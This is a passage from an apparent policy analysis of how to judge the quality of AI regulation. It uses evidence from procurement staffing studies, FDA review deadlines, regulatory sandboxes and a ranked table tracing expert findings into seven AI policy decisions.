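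These effects are about ten times as large as a simple comparison suggests, so they depend heavily on whether the instrument is valid. A manager's death could delay a contract directly, for example because nobody else knew the supplier, even if the office stayed as competent. The survey also records employees' opinions of their own work. Still, the study is probably the best evidence that competent officials get better results on complex tasks. Cooperation within the office seemed to matter more than individual skills, which suggests that an AI regulator should consider both whom it hires and whether its lawyers and engineers work together.

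*Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) covers a larger and simpler set of decisions, 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies. Many purchasing officials worked with more than one organisation. If a hospital starts to pay less for the same medicine after it switches to a new official, that official probably deserves the credit. Differences among officials and among organisations together explained 39% of the variation in the prices of closely matched goods, and each accounted for about half of that share. An earlier version of the paper reported 60%, according to Decarolis and colleagues, so the share is sensitive to the method or the data.

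A Russian procurement rule favoured domestic goods by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. Prices fell by 12% when the least effective quarter of buyers managed the purchases, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. The same rule can therefore have very different effects depending on who carries it out. This is a good reason to doubt that the AI Act will work equally well in 27 countries, or that a government can safely copy another's AI law unless it has similar staff.

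Both studies apply most directly to buying AI, which CAISI already helps federal agencies do. They are weaker evidence about writing AI rules, because a rule has no outcome as easy to measure as a purchase's price and delivery date. The findings also concern general purchasing competence, so they do not show how much an extra machine-learning specialist would contribute.

### Evidence from drug reviews

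The FDA resembles an AI regulator more closely, since its staff judge a company's evidence about a risky product. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of staff funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or company fees. This is mildly reassuring for New York if its new AI office charges the developers it supervises. However, the finding concerns speed and does not show whether fees made reviewers more lenient.

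The median review took 26.6 months before the 1992 law that introduced the fees, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. At 3.3 months per 100 extra people, each 100 cut a typical review by about an eighth. The effect must shrink as an agency grows. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, which at the same rate would have cut reviews by about 45 months, much longer than the median review took before the law.

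*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* cites a study by Olson that also found reviews took longer when the FDA's workload was heavier, even after the agency received more money. But the law that introduced the fees also set deadlines, so it is difficult to separate the effect of extra staff from the effect of the deadlines. For AI, the staffing result applies best to work that arrives in a queue, such as sandbox applications and incident reports. It is less relevant to a decision like the one on Fable 5, where adding 100 people in three days would not have helped.

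Faster reviews were not always better. Under the 1992 law, the FDA risked losing fee income if it missed its deadlines for too many drugs. Carpenter and colleagues' 2012 study shows that approvals clustered just before the deadline. For urgent drugs with a six-month limit, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

Among 337 drugs, the odds of a later black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were about 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for other drugs. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high, though withdrawals are rare, so that figure is probably imprecise. The researchers adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the drug and the company's experience, but some of the difference may remain because reviewers take until the deadline to decide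 the hardest cases.

AI regulators also face deadlines, and the AI Office has two weeks to close each formal warning from the Scientific Panel. If it closes most of them in the last day or two, someone should check whether those decisions hold up as well as the earlier ones.

Staff cuts at the FDA may soon provide stronger evidence. In April 2025 the agency cut about 3,500 posts, according to *Innovative strategies for early detection of cardiotoxicity*. More than one in six employees lost their jobs, but the division that answers questions about drug safety lost between 75% and 90% of its staff. Because the cuts were uneven, researchers could compare how the work of different divisions changed. The results would help show what happens when a government suddenly loses expertise, a real risk for AI institutes with short-term staff.

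### Studies of AI bodies

Studies that measure whether an AI body improved a government's rules are hard to find. The fintech studies mostly examined firms. Paul and Åm's study of Norway's sandbox probably comes closest to examining an AI scheme's effect on its own regulator.

The researchers relied largely on officials' own accounts. They quote a Norwegian participant at a 2022 workshop, who said the authority was having discussions about AI that it "could only dream about having a year ago". Such enthusiasm is evidence of learning, but people are poor judges of how much they have learned, and this person was describing the scheme to other specialists.

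A follow-up study could test directly whether officials learn from sandbox projects. Officials who had worked on one and colleagues who had not could each review the same AI product, and outside experts could count the problems each official missed. The authority would have to assign staff to projects at random, or at least test them beforehand, because it presumably gives these projects to people who already know about AI. The result would be rough in such a small agency, but more informative than another round of interviews.

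### Following findings into decisions

Process tracing needs only one case at a time, so it suits a field with few decisions. The table ranks seven cases by how well public evidence connects an expert finding or piece of advice to an official decision. The importance of the decision does not affect the ranking.

| Rank | Finding and decision | What supports the link | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
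| 1 | The EU's 2018 expert group and the AI Act's preamble | The preamble repeats the group's seven requirements | Evidence that they changed any binding duty |
| 2 | The Scientific Panel and the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | The Commission says members contributed questions | Which questions they wrote |
| 3 | Utah's AI office and the chatbot law | The timing, a legal duty to report to legislators, and a similar approach in an earlier agreement | Drafts that show where the wording came from |
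| 4 | California's expert report and SB 53 | The governor asked for the report, and parts of the law match it | A way to separate its influence from that of the earlier bill |
| 5 | CAISI's tests and the end of the controls on Fable 5 | CAISI tested the new safeguards before the government lifted the controls | The government's reasons |
| 6 | Spain's sandbox and its guides | The same authorities worked on both | Which advice came from the 12 systems |
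| 7 | AISI's Mythos test and British policy | AISI published its results within a week | A decision that depended on them |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. Utah ranks above California because its legal defence for companies that take specified precautions resembles the AI office's earlier agreement with a chatbot developer. California's bill protected whistleblowers before the experts published their draft, so the draft cannot be the source of those protections.

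More documents could show a stronger or weaker link between Utah's office and the bill. If the list of precautions first appeared in the office's report to legislators and then in the bill, the link would be very strong. If a legislator had circulated the same list before the office opened, the office could claim little credit for it.

The Fable 5 case ranks low even though the decision was the most urgent of the seven. The account of CAISI's opinion comes from Anthropic, and officials may have been persuaded by the company's promise of earlier access to its models rather than by that opinion.

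Process tracing can also show that a finding had no effect. Norway's data protection authority advised changing the law on welfare data and nothing seemed to happen, so its influence stopped at a known point. AISI's finding on recursive self-improvement got further, since the prime minister cited it publicly, but the government ruled out a British AI law within days.

The best-documented links in the table lead to the least consequential decisions, a preamble and a list of questions. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence. Governments may also be more open about advice when little depends on it than when a decision is urgent or affects national security. If so, the public record will make expert bodies look less influential than they are.

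Governments could fix much of this with little effort. At the time of each major decision on AI, an official could write one page listing the findings the decision-maker had read, which of them changed the decision, and which the decision-maker rejected. The page could stay secret for a few years if necessary, as long as an auditor could read it sooner. An official might still exaggerate how carefully the decision-maker had studied the evidence, but that would be harder than when recounting the decision later from memory.

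### Whether quality is too political to score

Many people would object that a good rule reflects what voters want, and that a panel of experts cannot score a political choice out of 100. The dispute over the AI Act's amendments supports this objection. Raposo believes the Act overregulates and sets excessive requirements for high-risk systems, and so sees a delay that leaves those requirements in place as a missed opportunity. Someone who fears discrimination by hiring software could see the same delay as a loss of protection. The two would score the amendments differently even if they agreed on every fact.

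The objection largely holds for proportionality but is much weaker for accuracy and workability. Two people who disagree about whether the state should regulate hiring software can still agree that a rule misdescribes how the software works or that five testers could not apply it consistently.

Experts can help assess whether a rule is proportionate, if they leave the final judgement to others. Suppose a rule costs companies €10 million a year and prevents 200 unfair promotion decisions. It is worth having if preventing each one is worth more than €50,000. Experts can estimate the cost and the number of decisions prevented, while ministers and voters decide whether the cost is acceptable. Without these estimates, ministers and voters would be arguing about facts and values at the same time.

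A subtler objection, and a harder one to answer, is that choosing what to measure is itself political, and officials will work towards whatever they have to report. Congress could easily see whether FDA reviewers met a deadline, while the harm from a rushed approval took years to appear. An AI office that had to maximise a single quality score might likewise avoid difficult subjects and write narrow technical rules that are easy to get right.

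For that reason, scorers should publish the five measures separately and never add them up. They should also include people with opposing views and report how each side scored the rule. If industry and civil society agree that a rule is accurate and workable but disagree about whether it is proportionate, ministers know that more technical advice will not settle that disagreement. If they disagree about accuracy, it would be worth paying for a test.
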